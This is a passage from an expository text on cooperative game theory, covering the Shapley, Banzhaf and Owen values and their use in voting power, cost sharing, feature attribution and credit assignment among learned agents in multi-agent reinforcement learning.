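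The core can also be empty. In Serrano's example, any two of three voters can win a prize of 1. However the three divide the prize, some pair gets less than all of it and would do better without the third voter. No agreement is stable, even though the three voters obviously matter equally.

A rule that always picks from the core can also behave oddly as a measure of importance. *Core and monotonic allocation methods* (1998) shows that with four or more players, any such rule can give a member of a coalition less when that coalition becomes worth more and nothing else changes. The Shapley value never does this, because the change can only raise the members' marginal contributions. The core also has little relevance to robots on a rescue team, because they can't leave for a better offer.

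### From payments to votes

In *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954), Shapley and Martin Shubik applied the value to legislatures. They wanted to detect biases in a voting system before anyone knew how its members would vote. A coalition is worth 1 if it has enough votes to pass a motion and 0 if it doesn't. In each order of joining, exactly one voter, called pivotal, turns a losing coalition into a winning one. A voter's Shapley value is the proportion of orders in which that voter is pivotal.

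Serrano considers a parliament of 100 seats in which two parties have 48 seats each and four parties have one each. A motion needs 51 votes. A small party is pivotal only if it arrives fourth, after one large party and two small ones. This happens in a tenth of the possible orders, so the small parties get 0.1 each and the large ones 0.3. A large party has 48 times as many seats as a small one but only three times as much power, because each large party needs small ones to beat the other.

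The Shapley value, originally an expected payment, was now a measure of power, although Shapley still linked the two. Felsenthal and Machover quote him as writing that in voting games "the acquisition of power is the payoff". John Banzhaf, a lawyer interested in whether American voting systems treated citizens equally, rejected this approach in 1965. He thought it unreasonable to treat legislators as players maximising their winnings, and defined power as the ability to affect the outcome.

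The method in *One Man, 3.312 Votes* (Banzhaf, 1968) is to list every way the voters could vote and count the cases in which a given voter could change the result by voting differently. Banzhaf gave all combinations equal weight because nobody can say in advance which will occur most often. In Serrano's parliament, each large party can change the result in 16 of the 32 combinations of the other parties' votes, and each small party in 6. Their Banzhaf values are therefore 0.5 and about 0.19, and all six add up to 1.75. The total can exceed 1, unlike shares of a prize of 1, because several parties may each be able to change the same result.

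Banzhaf applied the count to the Electoral College in two steps. He first calculated how often a state's bloc of electoral votes could decide the presidency, and then how often one resident could decide the state's vote. By this measure, a voter in New York had 3.312 times the power of a citizen in another part of the country. He stressed that the figure described the rules and the distribution of population, not anyone's real chance of swaying a particular election. A Republican in a solidly Democratic state has less influence in practice than the count suggests. The same caution applies to an agent's score if it averages over coalitions whose members would never work together.

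The British geneticist Lionel Penrose had published essentially the same measure in 1946, but few people noticed. According to Felsenthal and Machover, forgetting his work led researchers for decades to confuse a voter's expected share of a fixed prize with a voter's influence over what happens. They compare a committee that decides by majority with one of the same size that requires unanimity. With three members, the Shapley value gives each member 1/3 in both cases, but a member can change the result half the time under majority rule and a quarter of the time under unanimity.

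The sociologist James Coleman had made a related objection in 1971. He argued that a vote usually decides whether a group will take some action, and that the winners can't split the consequences among themselves. Likewise, the rescue team's 30 rescues are not a prize for its members to split, so influence is the more natural of the two ideas to apply to it.

### The axioms without a prize to divide

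Symmetry is easy to justify even when no money is involved. If exchanging two agents never affects the score, nothing in the score justifies giving them different values. But a symmetric measure doesn't reflect differences that the characteristic function leaves out, such as one robot costing ten times as much as the other. Some later measures, including the Owen value for players in groups and the Myerson value for players linked by a graph, also depend on how the players are organised.

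The null-player axiom is also reasonable, as long as we remember that "never makes a difference" refers only to the coalitions and conditions in the game. A backup radio adds nothing in any exercise where the main radio works. Its value of zero is correct for those exercises, but the team may still need it if the main radio fails.

Additivity makes sense when the analyst adds or averages scores. Narahari gives the example of a cricket match in which the coin toss matters. A player's value before the toss should be the average of the player's values after winning and after losing it, weighted by the probability of each outcome. Similarly, if earthquakes are equally likely by day and by night, we get the same answer whether we calculate the robots' values for each case and average them, or average the worths first and then calculate the values.

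Additivity is much less useful when the score isn't a sum. Under the funding agency's rule that only 18 or more rescues count as a success, the Shapley values are 1/2 for the scout, 1/2 for the digger and 0 for the carrier, which can't be worked out from 8, 17 and 5. Voting has the same problem. Shapley and Shubik claimed that any other way of assigning power would violate symmetry or additivity, and cited Shapley's 1953 proof. Felsenthal and Machover object that the proof covers all games, and that adding two voting games can produce a coalition worth 2, which no voting game allows. Pradeep Dubey gave a correct proof in 1975 using a different axiom, which Felsenthal and Machover don't find compelling for a measure of power.

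Of the axioms, efficiency loses the most justification when there is nothing to divide. A company can't pay out more than it earned, but any number of robots can be essential to the same rescue. The remaining argument for the axiom is that when someone asks how a total of 30 came about, it's convenient to have parts that add up to 30. But the analyst then has to accept that one player's number can fall simply because another player now has a claim on the same total.

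In an example from Felsenthal and Machover, a motion needs three votes, and only three of a committee's four members have a vote. Each of the three can decide the result only when the other two are both in favour, which happens in a quarter of the combinations. If the fourth member gets a vote too, each member can decide the result when exactly two of the other three are in favour, which happens in three cases out of eight. The original members have become more influential, but their Shapley values fall from 1/3 to 1/4, because four equal values now have to add up to 1. Rescaling the Banzhaf values to add up to 1 has the same effect. In *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index* (1979), Dubey and Shapley warned that this common rescaling was less harmless than it looked.

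## Players that are not people, 1967 to 2017

Economists want to know what land contributes to a harvest, even though only people can claim a share of it. In *Ownership and the Production Function*, Shapley and Shubik (1967) applied the Shapley value to farming under several forms of ownership, including the feudal system, the village commune and the corporation. Their players are still people, who own the land or supply the labour.

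In one of these models, as Shapley summarised it, many small farmers each own a plot and do some of the work. Let f(l) be the crop that l units of labour would produce on all the land. A group with half the land and l units of labour produces half of f(l). If C is the total land and L the total labour, a farmer with land cᵢ and labour lᵢ has a value of about

f(L) × [ A × cᵢ/C + (1 − A) × lᵢ/L ].

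Here A is the average of f between 0 and L, divided by f(L). It is 1/2 if every unit of labour adds the same amount to the crop, and 2/3 if the crop grows with the square root of labour. In the second case, a farmer who owns 3% of the land and does 1% of the work gets about 2.3% of the crop. The formula gives land and labour separate shares, although neither is a player.

We can also make the field a player. The landlord had a value of 50 and the two peasants 20 each. If a coalition's worth is the crop it can grow, the field gets the 50, and the landlord, who does no work, gets 0. But if nobody may enter the field without the landlord's permission, the field and the landlord are both indispensable, so they get 32.5 each and the peasants get 12.5 each. The landlord and the field now have 65 between them instead of 50, although nothing about the farm has changed.

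### Landings that share a runway

A player can also be an event, such as an aircraft landing. Littlechild and Owen (1973), in *A Simple Expression for the Shapley Value in a Special Case*, showed that an existing rule for airport landing charges gives the Shapley value of a suitable game. The survey *Airport Problems* (2014) describes the players as airlines, "or rather plane movements". The worth of a coalition is a cost. A runway long enough for the largest aircraft also serves every smaller one, so a set of landings costs as much as the one that needs the longest runway.

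Suppose three landings need runways costing 6, 12 and 24. All three use the first stretch, which costs 6, so they pay 2 each. The second and third also use the next stretch, which costs another 6, so they pay 3 each. The third pays the remaining 12 alone. The total charges are 2, 5 and 17. Shapley's axioms give the same answer, because each stretch is a game in which its users are interchangeable and the other landings are null players, and additivity lets us sum the three games.

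Shapley's uniqueness proof covers all games, including many that cannot arise from sharing the cost of a runway. Dubey (1982), in *The Shapley Value as Aircraft Landing Fees*, therefore started from properties that a division of runway costs should have, and proved that here too only the Shapley value satisfies them.

Leave-one-out charges would cover only half the cost of the runway, because removing either of the smaller landings would save nothing and removing the largest would save 12. In *Aircraft Landing Fees*, Littlechild and Thompson (1977) considered congestion negligible at most airports, so charging for delays wouldn't help much either. They looked instead for ways to share the construction cost among types of aircraft. A landing has no interests of its own, but someone has to pay the whole bill, so the efficiency axiom is as easy to justify here as for a group dividing a profit.

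### What the mathematics requires of a player

The Shapley formula requires only that each player can be present or absent, and that every combination of present players has a worth.

Landings meet both conditions easily, since an engineer can estimate the cost of a runway for any list of landings without building it. Football teams meet the second condition less easily. *A model-based restricted shapley value to measure the players' contribution* (2026) points out that only groups of exactly eleven footballers have a non-zero worth, while a team uses 20 or more over a season. The full squad can't play at once, so its worth is zero, and the ordinary Shapley values would also add up to zero. The paper uses a restricted version of the value instead.

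Attributes do not easily meet the first condition. A robot always has some speed, so an analyst who wants to remove it has to substitute a value, such as zero or the average speed of similar robots. The analyst also has to accept odd combinations, such as a robot with speed and health but no policy. The number of combinations can be large. A 2022 experiment in a simulation called Arena used policies and attributes as its 15 players, which gives 32,768 coalitions.

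### Brain regions and model inputs

Neuroscientists often study a part of the brain by damaging or silencing it and observing what the animal can no longer do. *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks* (Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues, 2004) models such experiments as a game. The players are elements of a network, and an experimenter removes a player by disabling that element. The worth of a coalition is how well the network performs with only those elements intact.

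Their method, multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis, disables different combinations of elements. Disabling one at a time would miss the importance of regions that can replace each other, like the two diggers on the rescue team. Keinan and colleagues tried the method on a model of a nervous system and on data from experiments that temporarily switched off brain regions. The worths from those experiments describe a brain that has not had time to adapt to the loss.

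In *Who Does What in Deep Learning*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) apply the same method to the units of artificial neural networks that generate text, images and speech. Each unit gets a separate score for each pixel or word in the output, which may contain thousands of them.

Several methods had already treated a model's inputs as players when *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) brought six explanation methods into one family. The paper represents a coalition as a row of ones and zeros, with one digit for each input, and a mapping converts the row into a form the model can process. In LIME, one of the six methods, a player can be a word in a text or a patch of an image, and a zero might delete the word or replace the patch with the average of the neighbouring pixels.

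Most models can't run with an input missing. SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's method, therefore defines a coalition's worth as the model's expected output given the values of the inputs that are present. They also allow an approximation that averages the output as if the inputs were independent.

The two averages can give very different scores. Suppose a model multiplies input 1 by 10 and ignores input 2, which always equals input 1. Both inputs are 1 in the case we want to explain and 1/2 on average, so the output is 10, the base value is 5, and there are 5 points to share. Under SHAP's definition, knowing either input reveals the other, so each alone is worth all 5 points and each gets 2.5, even though the model never uses input 2. If the average ignores the relation between the inputs, input 1 gets 5 and input 2 gets 0.

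An input can have a SHAP value of zero even if the model uses it. For a linear model with independent inputs, the SHAP value is the input's weight times the difference between its value and its average. If a model adds 2,000 to a house's predicted price for every square metre and the average house has 80 square metres, size has a SHAP value of 40,000 for a house with 100 square metres. For a house with 80, the value is zero, even if size affects the model's predictions more than any other input.

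Lundberg and Lee proved that only one set of scores in their family has three properties: the scores and the base value add up to the output, inputs missing from the original case get zero, and the scores meet Young's strong monotonicity condition. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that the result assumes a fixed worth function and does not determine which one to use. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* lists fifteen Shapley-based methods, which between them use nine ways of removing an input.

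### Attributes inside the characteristic function

A coalition's worth often depends on its members' skills and equipment. One way to model this is to keep the agents as players and let these attributes determine v.

Ieong and Shoham (2006), in *Multi-Attribute Coalitional Games*, start with a table A that lists how much of each attribute each agent has. For each attribute, an "aggregator" combines the entries of a coalition's members into one number, often by adding them up. A function w then turns these pooled numbers into the coalition's worth:

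v(S) = w(a(A, S)),

where a(A, S) is the list of pooled attributes. In one of their examples, agents own gold, silver, copper and iron. The aggregators add up the amount of each metal, and w multiplies each total by its market price and adds the results. When a price changes, only w has to change.

If w is a weighted sum, as it is here, additivity makes the Shapley value easy to calculate. We can find an agent's value for each attribute separately and add these up with the same weights. For the metals, the Shapley value is the market price of what the agent owns. The shortcut fails when a team needs attributes in combination, as the rescue team does because it must both find people and dig them out.

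Pooling can also lose information. Ieong and Shoham compare two football teams. One has a different player for each of four positions, while the other has one player who can fill all four and teammates who are all limited to the same one. If we pool each skill separately, both teams cover every position, though only the first can fill all four at once. An aggregator defined over several skills together can distinguish the teams, but it makes the game more complicated.

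Metulini and Gnecco (2022), in *Measuring players' importance in basketball using the generalized Shapley value*, also keep attributes inside v. They used 21,735 games from the National Basketball Association (NBA) to estimate an equation relating a team's chance of winning to both sides' shooting, turnovers, offensive rebounds and free throws. They then entered each lineup's figures into the equation and used the resulting probability of winning as the lineup's worth. The statistics therefore affect the athletes' values but are not assigned values themselves.

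Fewer than five athletes can't form a lineup, so Metulini and Gnecco give them a worth of 0. Once five have arrived, later arrivals add nothing. The worth of the whole squad then depends on which five came first, which an ordinary characteristic function doesn't allow. They use a generalised Shapley value that takes account of the order within a coalition. The fifth athlete to arrive gets the lineup's entire probability of winning, and everyone else gets 0. Averaged over orders, an athlete's estimated value becomes

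(average win probability of the lineups that include the athlete) ÷ (number of athletes).

They applied this to the 2020–21 Utah Jazz, using the 107 lineups that had played for more than four minutes, out of 462 possible five-player lineups from 11 athletes. Mike Conley came first with 0.0504, ahead of Rudy Gobert, the favourite in online debates, with 0.0487. Multiplying by 11 gives average win probabilities of about 55% and 54%. The formula doesn't account for how well the other four would do with an average replacement, so an ordinary athlete who always plays with stars would also get a high score.

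Metulini and Gnecco also built lineups one athlete at a time, recalculating the values after each choice. With Gobert certain to play, they chose Donovan Mitchell first to join him. With Conley injured, the same procedure left Mitchell out of the lineup.

### Attributes as players

Another way to include attributes is to make each one a player. *MVP-Shapley* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) does this to choose the most valuable athlete in a basketball game. Its NBA data have 35 statistics for each athlete, and every statistic of every athlete is a separate player. The worth of a set of statistics is the probability of winning that a model predicts from them. An athlete's score is the total value of their statistics when the data list their team first, minus the total when the data list it second. One reason for this approach is that online basketball games often put strangers together, so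 few lineups repeat often enough to compare.

When attributes are kept inside the characteristic function v, we can measure how much each agent matters with the attributes it has, which is what a coach needs to know when picking a team. Treating each agent's attributes as separate players shows which attributes of which agents matter, which is more useful to an engineer deciding whether to improve a robot's speed or its policy. This second method also requires a way to switch off one attribute while the rest of the agent keeps working.

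An attribute's score depends on how the analyst lists the attributes. In the NBA data, Sun and colleagues found that the score difference while an athlete was on court and a rating of the athlete's defence influenced the predictions most. They replaced the exact defensive rating with a few broad bands, partly to bring their rankings closer to experts' votes. They proved that only their method satisfies Shapley's axioms, but the theorem applies to the statistics, not to the athletes' totals.

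The Shapley values of an agent's attributes may not add up to the agent's own Shapley value. In an example from Ieong and Shoham, agent 1 has two attributes and agent 2 has one. A single attribute is worth 0, any two are worth 6, and all three are worth 10. If the agents are the players, agent 1 is worth 6 alone and agent 2 is worth 0, so their Shapley values are 8 and 2. If the attributes are the players, each gets 10/3 because they are interchangeable, so agent 1's two attributes total about 6.7 instead of 8.

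Ieong and Shoham used this example to study stable divisions. Giving all 10 to agent 1 is stable when the agents are the players, because agent 2 can't earn anything alone. When the attributes are the players, every stable division gives each attribute at least 2, including agent 2's.

### Splitting one agent into parts

The effect can be much larger. Suppose a task is worth 1 and two agents are both indispensable, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. If the first agent is instead described as a policy and three attributes (speed, health and attack power), and the task fails if any of them is missing, there are five interchangeable players with 1/5 each. The first agent's parts total 4/5, and the second agent drops from 1/2 to 1/5, even though the agents and the task have not changed.

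The last player to arrive gets all the credit, and four of the five players belong to the first agent. The same thing happened when the landlord and the field became separate players.

Splitting a player can also change the ranking. On the rescue team, the scout had a value of 8, the digger 17 and the carrier 5. If we split the scout into four parts that are useless without one another, each part gets 3.4, for a total of 13.6. The digger's value falls to 12.4 and the carrier's to 4, so the scout now ranks above the digger.

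Splitting an agent into interchangeable parts has the opposite effect. *Applied cooperative game theory* (Wiese, 2010) discusses a game in which players 1 and 2 each have a left glove, player 3 has a right glove, and a pair is worth 1. The Shapley values are 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3. The same values would apply if the left gloves were two sensors on one robot, either of which is enough, and the right glove were the robot's human operator. The two sensors would total 1/3, but the robot would get 1/2 as a single player. A designer who adds a backup sensor and scores each sensor separately would therefore lower the robot's total.

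Splitting an agent into parts affects other measures differently. In the game with two indispensable agents, the second agent's leave-one-out score stays at 1 however we divide the first, because the task always fails without the second agent. The second agent's Banzhaf value falls from 1/2 to 1/16 when we divide the first into four parts, because only one of the 16 combinations of those parts includes all four.

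The value of 1/5 is reasonable for comparing five components, but it is a mistake to add up four of these values and treat the total as the first agent's importance.

### The Owen value

Guillermo Owen, who had worked with Littlechild on runways, proposed a version of the Shapley value for players in groups in 1977. Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga (2008), in *The axiomatic approach to three values in games with coalition structure*, describe it as applying the Shapley value twice:

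1. Treat each group as one player and use the Shapley value to divide v(N) among the groups.
2. Inside each group, define a new game. The worth of a subset of the group is the Shapley value that the subset would get in the game among groups if its other members were absent. Use the Shapley value of this new game to divide the group's share among its members.

The result is the average of a player's marginal contributions over all orders in which the members of each group arrive one after another, without outsiders in between. For a player i in a group G of g players, with m groups in all, the formula is

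Owen value of i = the sum, over all sets H of other groups and all subsets T of G without i, of

[ h!(m − h − 1)! / m! ] × [ t!(g − t − 1)! / g! ] × [ v(H ∪ T ∪ {i}) − v(H ∪ T) ],

where h is the number of groups in H and t is the number of players in T. In v, H stands for all the members of its groups.

In the example of the two indispensable agents, the first agent's four parts form one group and the second agent forms another. A part of the first agent makes a difference only if the second agent and the other three parts have already joined. The second agent's group comes first with probability 1/2, and the part comes last in its own group with probability 1/4, so the part's Owen value is 1/8. The four parts total 1/2, and the second agent gets 1/2, as it did before the split.

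| Player | Two players | Five players, no groups | Five players, Owen value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 1/2 | 4/5 in total | 1/2 in total |
| Each part of the first agent | | 1/5 | 1/8 |
| Second agent | 1/2 | 1/5 | 1/2 |

The Owen value also restores the rescue team's values to 8, 17 and 5, with 2 for each part of the scout. In Ieong and Shoham's example, agent 1's two attributes get 4 each and agent 2's single attribute gets 2, which matches the agents' own values of 8 and 2. The two sensors get 1/4 each, so their total is again 1/2.

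The Owen value satisfies efficiency, additivity and the null-player axiom, but it replaces ordinary symmetry with two weaker conditions. *Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value* (2025) calls them symmetry within unions (groups) and symmetry between unions. Interchangeable players in the same group get equal values, and groups that are interchangeable as wholes get equal totals. Calvo and Gutiérrez (2013) stress that the same principles apply within groups and between them. Two interchangeable players in different groups can get different values, as the second agent and any part of the first do here.

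Grouping also reduces the number of coalitions an analyst has to test, because the Owen value uses only coalitions that split at most one group. With two agents of four parts each, that is 60 of the 256 coalitions.

### Choosing the groups

The Owen value may be unfair if the parts are people. Suppose five people are all indispensable to a project, and four of them form a union. Without the union, each of the five would get 1/5. With it, the four members get 1/8 each and the fifth person gets 1/2. Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga call this the Harsanyi paradox, after the economist John Harsanyi, who pointed out in 1977 that players in such games would do better to bargain alone.

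One remedy is to weight the groups by size when dividing the total between them. The union then gets 4/5 and the outsider 1/5, as if there were no groups. For people, this may well be fairer, because each of the four gives up something by joining the union. For the agent with a policy and three attributes, weighting brings back the original problem, because the number of parts reflects only how finely the analyst described the agent. The numbers are the same in both cases, so whether to weight by size depends on what the players are.

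When the players are aircraft landings, the number of players can affect what each airline pays. Vasquez-Brage, van den Nouweland and Garcia-Jurado (1997), in *Owen's Coalitional Value and Aircraft Landing Fees*, applied the Owen value to the runway problem. Suppose one airline makes two small landings that need a runway costing 6, and another makes one large landing that needs a runway costing 24. If the landings are ungrouped, the first airline pays 4 and the second pays 20. Under the Owen value, with landings grouped by airline, they pay 3 and 21. If the first airline made 50 small landings, it would still pay only 3 under the Owen value, or 0.06 per landing. That makes sense if the fee is for access to the runway, but not if it is for use.

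An analyst can also group the same players differently. In the game with a policy and three attributes, we could put the first agent's policy in one group with the second agent, which is mostly a policy too, and the three attributes in another. The first agent's policy and the second agent then get 1/4 each and the attributes get 1/6 each, so the first agent's parts total 3/4. This grouping suits a developer who wants to compare decision-making with hardware, but the totals for each agent again depend on how we described them. If two robots share a map, no grouping by robot is obviously right, because the Owen value requires the map to belong to exactly one group.

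Even when grouping by agent is the natural choice, it fixes only the agents' totals. If we list a fourth indispensable attribute for the first agent, the agent's total stays at 1/2, but the value of its policy falls from 1/8 to 1/10.

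## Learned agents as players, 2020 to 2025

If each agent is a single player, the analyst doesn't have to decide how finely to divide it, but still has to decide what replaces a missing agent. Researchers began to compare the options once they had teams of agents that learn.

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its policy to earn more. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents do this in the same environment. A cooperative team usually gets one reward for its joint results, such as a point for each shelf that warehouse robots deliver. Every robot receives the point, including any that didn't help, so the reward doesn't show which robots earned it.

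A coalitional game can help during training by giving each agent its own reward. *Rollout-based Shapley Values for Explainable Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ruggeri, Emanuelsson and colleagues, 2024) describes SQDDPG, a 2020 algorithm that trains a neural network to estimate what each agent adds to each coalition in a given situation. The algorithm then divides the team's reward according to the resulting Shapley values. The aim is to learn from fewer episodes (complete runs of the task).

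According to Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), training methods of this kind assumed a fixed number of agents. Their paper, *Shapley Machine*, extended the approach to teams in which developers control only some of the members. A later version, *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), includes a variant that drops the efficiency axiom and corresponds to the Banzhaf value. This variant did better in some conditions.

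Values that help train a team may be poor measures of its agents' contributions afterwards. Ruggeri and colleagues used SQDDPG to train three predators that chase one prey. They removed all randomness from the simulation, so running each of the eight coalitions once gave exact Shapley values. Over 1,000 episodes, SQDDPG's own estimates matched the exact values only slightly better than random numbers did. One reason is that its estimates are accurate only if training has gone well. This limits their use, because developers most need to examine teams whose training went badly. Simulating the finished team with some agents missing gave much better estimates.

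### Estimating the values by simulation

Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez (2021), in *Collective eXplainable AI*, had introduced this way of assessing a trained team. To estimate the value of agent i, they repeat four steps M times:

1. Draw a random coalition of the other agents.
2. Run an episode with that coalition and agent i, using stand-ins for everyone else, and record the team's reward.
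3. Run another episode with the same coalition but with a stand-in for i as well.
4. Subtract the second reward from the first.

The estimate is the average difference:

value of i ≈ (1/M) × the sum of (reward with i − reward without i).

Estimating one agent's value takes 2M episodes, so a team of n agents takes 2Mn. The number of episodes therefore grows in proportion to the number of agents, although Heuillet and colleagues describe the amount of computation as depending only on M. Exact calculation scales much worse, because each additional agent doubles the number of coalitions. On a six-core desktop processor, estimating the values of five agents took about one hour with M = 100 and ten hours with M = 1,000.

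### Predators and apple pickers

Heuillet and colleagues' first environment also has three predators and one prey. The predators share a reward for catching the prey and lose points for hitting obstacles or leaving the screen. The researchers trained five teams with the same settings because training involves chance.

Although all the predators had the same speed, some caught the prey much more often than others, and ranking the predators by Shapley value gave the same order as ranking them by catches. Heuillet and colleagues suggest that the shared reward caused the imbalance, since a predator gets the same reward whether or not it helped.

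They then gave the predators speeds of 0.2, 0.8 and 2.0. The fastest made the most catches and had the highest value, and the slowest had a value close to zero. When they varied only one predator's speed, its value rose with its speed.

The number of catches is an imperfect check, because a predator that drives the prey towards a teammate may be indispensable without ever catching anything. Ruggeri and colleagues, who repeated both experiments, also found that the values closely matched each predator's share of the catches. They suggest that one predator may have specialised in catching while the others patrolled. If so, the patrollers' values ought to be higher than their share of the catches.

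The second environment, Harvest, has six agents that pick apples on a small map. If they strip a tree bare, it stops producing, so a greedy team ends up with less. Five of the agents had nearly equal values, and the sixth had a value close to zero. In some episodes, Heuillet and colleagues saw the sixth agent wander around without picking apples, sometimes losing points by bumping into the edge of the map.

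They then removed this agent from the simulation altogether. The team's reward stayed at about 450, and the other agents' values hardly changed. This is good evidence that the team didn't need the agent, because the test didn't use a stand-in for it. But the other five agents had already trained alongside it, so the result doesn't show that they would have learned equally well without it.

Heuillet and colleagues also calculated values at intervals during training. After 2,000 training episodes, rewards had become less equal, and the values showed that one agent was contributing less than the rest. The values could not indicate whether the team was harvesting sustainably, because they depend on the total reward and not on when the agents earn it.

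Adding up all the agents' rewards makes sense for a team, but less so for agents with their own goals. *Explaining Decisions of Agents in Mixed Motive Games* (2025) calls Shapley values insufficient for games in which players sometimes cooperate and sometimes compete, because the payoffs are not usually collective.

### What to run in place of an absent agent

Heuillet and colleagues compared three ways to replace an absent agent's actions: copying those of a randomly chosen agent in the coalition, acting at random, and doing nothing.

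Much depends on this choice. Suppose, for example, that two agents pick 10 apples each, an agent acting at random picks 4, and a copy picks as many as the original.

| Stand-in | Nobody present | One agent present | Both present | Each agent's Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Acts at random | 8 | 14 | 20 | 6 |
| Copies a present agent | undefined | 20 | 20 | (20 − v(∅)) / 2 |

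Copying gives the empty coalition no score, because there is no agent to copy, so the analyst has to choose one. In this example, each agent's value is 10 if that score is 0, 6 if it is 8, and 0 if it is 20. With n agents, the chosen score has a weight of 1/n in each agent's value, or a third for three predators.

Heuillet and colleagues describe copying as the direct translation of standard practice in machine learning, where a missing input takes its value from other data. But those data are available even when every input is missing, whereas copying needs at least one agent present. When only one agent is present, the whole team performs that agent's actions. A lone predator's worth is therefore really the worth of three predators making the same moves, which may be useless from the other two's positions.

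In both environments, the three stand-ins gave plausible comparisons between agents, but the values differed a lot. In Harvest, the values obtained with copying differed by an average of 73.1 reward units from those obtained with doing nothing, and by 20.5 from those obtained with acting at random. If an idle team earns nothing, the six agents' values must add up to 450, an average of 75, so changing the stand-in can shift an agent's value by about as much as the average agent is worth.

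Heuillet and colleagues concluded that the most faithful way to represent an absent agent was to have it do nothing. Agents that move at random lose points at the edges of the map and strip trees bare, and Heuillet and colleagues argued that these losses lower the Shapley values.

The efficiency axiom casts doubt on that explanation. Exact Shapley values add up to the full team's score minus the score of a team made up entirely of stand-ins. The full team's score is the same whether stand-ins act at random or stay idle, because it has none. Random stand-ins can therefore lower the average value only if a random team scores more than an idle one, perhaps because wandering agents pick some apples by accident. The lower values would then correctly measure how much better a trained agent is than one that acts at random, instead of one that stays idle.

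Mahjoub, de Kock and colleagues (2023) point out in *Efficiently Quantifying Individual Agent Importance in Cooperative MARL* that an agent that does nothing can still affect its teammates, because it can get in their way and appears in their observations. Some simulators also have no action for doing nothing.

"Doing nothing" can also be defined in several ways for an absent agent. Ruggeri and colleagues applied the method to three antennas on a mobile phone mast, where each antenna's policy can raise its tilt, lower it or leave it alone. They switched absent antennas off completely, which a policy can't do, instead of leaving their tilt alone. When the antennas served 4, 8 and 16 users, their values were almost proportional to those numbers. The values therefore measure how much the network needs each antenna, so an antenna with many users would score highly even if its policy never adjusted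 the tilt.

### Which coalitions to draw

The Shapley value gives coalitions different weights, so a sampling method has to draw them with matching probabilities. Heuillet and colleagues don't specify the probabilities in their algorithm, which Mahjoub and colleagues describe as drawing from all coalitions that exclude the agent. If every coalition is equally likely, the algorithm estimates the Banzhaf value rather than the Shapley value.

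For the scout on the rescue team, the two ways of drawing compare as follows.

| Coalition the scout joins | Scout's contribution | Probability for the Shapley value | Equal probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Digger | 12 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| Carrier | 0 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| Digger and carrier | 18 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| **Average** | | **8** | **7.5** |

Ruggeri and colleagues state the correct probabilities. An easy way to sample coalitions with these probabilities is to pick a size from 0 to n − 1, with every size equally likely, and then a random coalition of that size.

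The difference grows with team size. With 20 agents, when all coalitions are equally likely to be drawn, about 1% of draws have four or fewer members, compared with 25% under the Shapley value's weighting. Running more episodes doesn't correct this, because the average converges to the wrong value.

Heuillet and colleagues compared their estimates with a calculation that used the proper weights and ran 1,000 episodes per coalition. For predators of equal speed, the two differed by 5% on average. When the speeds varied, the difference was 8% for the two faster predators and 53% for the slowest, whose value was so close to zero that a small error was a large percentage. The 5% difference suggests the estimates were accurate, but it doesn't show whether they were estimates of Shapley or Banzhaf values, because the two can be about that close. On the rescue team, the Banzhaf values are only 3%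 to 10% below the Shapley values.

### How many episodes are enough

Even with the right probabilities, an estimate varies from one sample to the next. The usual measure of this variation is the standard error, which is the standard deviation of the sampled contributions divided by the square root of M. If the contributions have a standard deviation of 10, then M = 1,000 gives

10 / √1,000 ≈ 0.32.

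For three agents, this takes 2 × 1,000 × 3 = 6,000 episodes. Halving the error takes four times as many episodes, or 24,000. The standard error of the difference between two agents' values is about 0.45, so a gap of less than about 0.9 could easily be due to chance. An error of 0.32 hardly matters if an agent's value is 50, but it may make it impossible to tell whether an agent with a value near zero helps or harms the team.

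For a team this small, running every coalition is a better use of the episodes than sampling. An analyst could run each of the eight coalitions 750 times, which also takes 6,000 episodes, and apply the Shapley weights to the average scores. If the variance in scores due to luck is the same in every coalition, the standard error is at most about 0.19, because every episode helps to estimate all three values. Larger teams make sampling necessary. With 20 agents and M = 1,000, sampling takes 40,000 episodes, while running every coalition just once would take more than a million.

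Another way to reduce the error is to start both episodes in a pair from the same random seed, a number that determines the simulator's random events, as Ruggeri and colleagues do. If the prey then makes the same first moves in both episodes, less of the difference between the scores comes from chance. If chance causes all the variation and sharing a seed gives the two scores a correlation of 0.8, a fifth as many episodes would give the same accuracy. The benefit is smaller if agent i's absence soon changes what everyone else does.

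The estimates also apply only to the policies that produced them, so sampling has to start again whenever the policy changes. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, where the players are the features an agent observes, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) instead train a network to predict the values and keep updating it.

### An agent's value at one moment

The average over many episodes doesn't explain what happened in any one of them, as Heuillet and colleagues acknowledge. Ruggeri and colleagues therefore start the simulated episodes from a chosen moment, which gives each agent's value for the rest of the task.

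In one chase of about 14 steps, a predator had almost no effect on the outcome after step 5, which suggests that a real robot in its position could have stopped to save energy. The values of the other two predators also fell sharply just before the catch, because both were so close to the prey that either could have caught it alone.

Mahjoub and colleagues use Agent Importance, a measure that takes less computation than exact Shapley values. At every step, they compare the team's reward with the reward it would have received if one agent had done nothing during that step. The average of these differences is a leave-one-out score, so the computation grows only in proportion to the number of agents. Computing exact Shapley values for a single step with 20 agents took about two hours.

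One test of the measure used agents that collect food in a grid world, where heavier items require more combined strength. The measure correctly ranked agents of strength 1, 2 and 3. In this task and a warehouse task, it correlated strongly with the exact Shapley values, although the Shapley values ranked the agents more consistently.

The measure leaves out an agent's earlier contributions, because both rewards start from a situation that the whole team has already brought about. An agent that spent twenty steps leading its teammates to the food gets no credit for it when they pick it up. Mahjoub and colleagues also examined a battle game in which the best strategy requires some soldiers to die early. These soldiers contribute nothing to later rewards, so their average scores are low even if the team couldn't win without their sacrifice.

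### Teams that have to stay the same size

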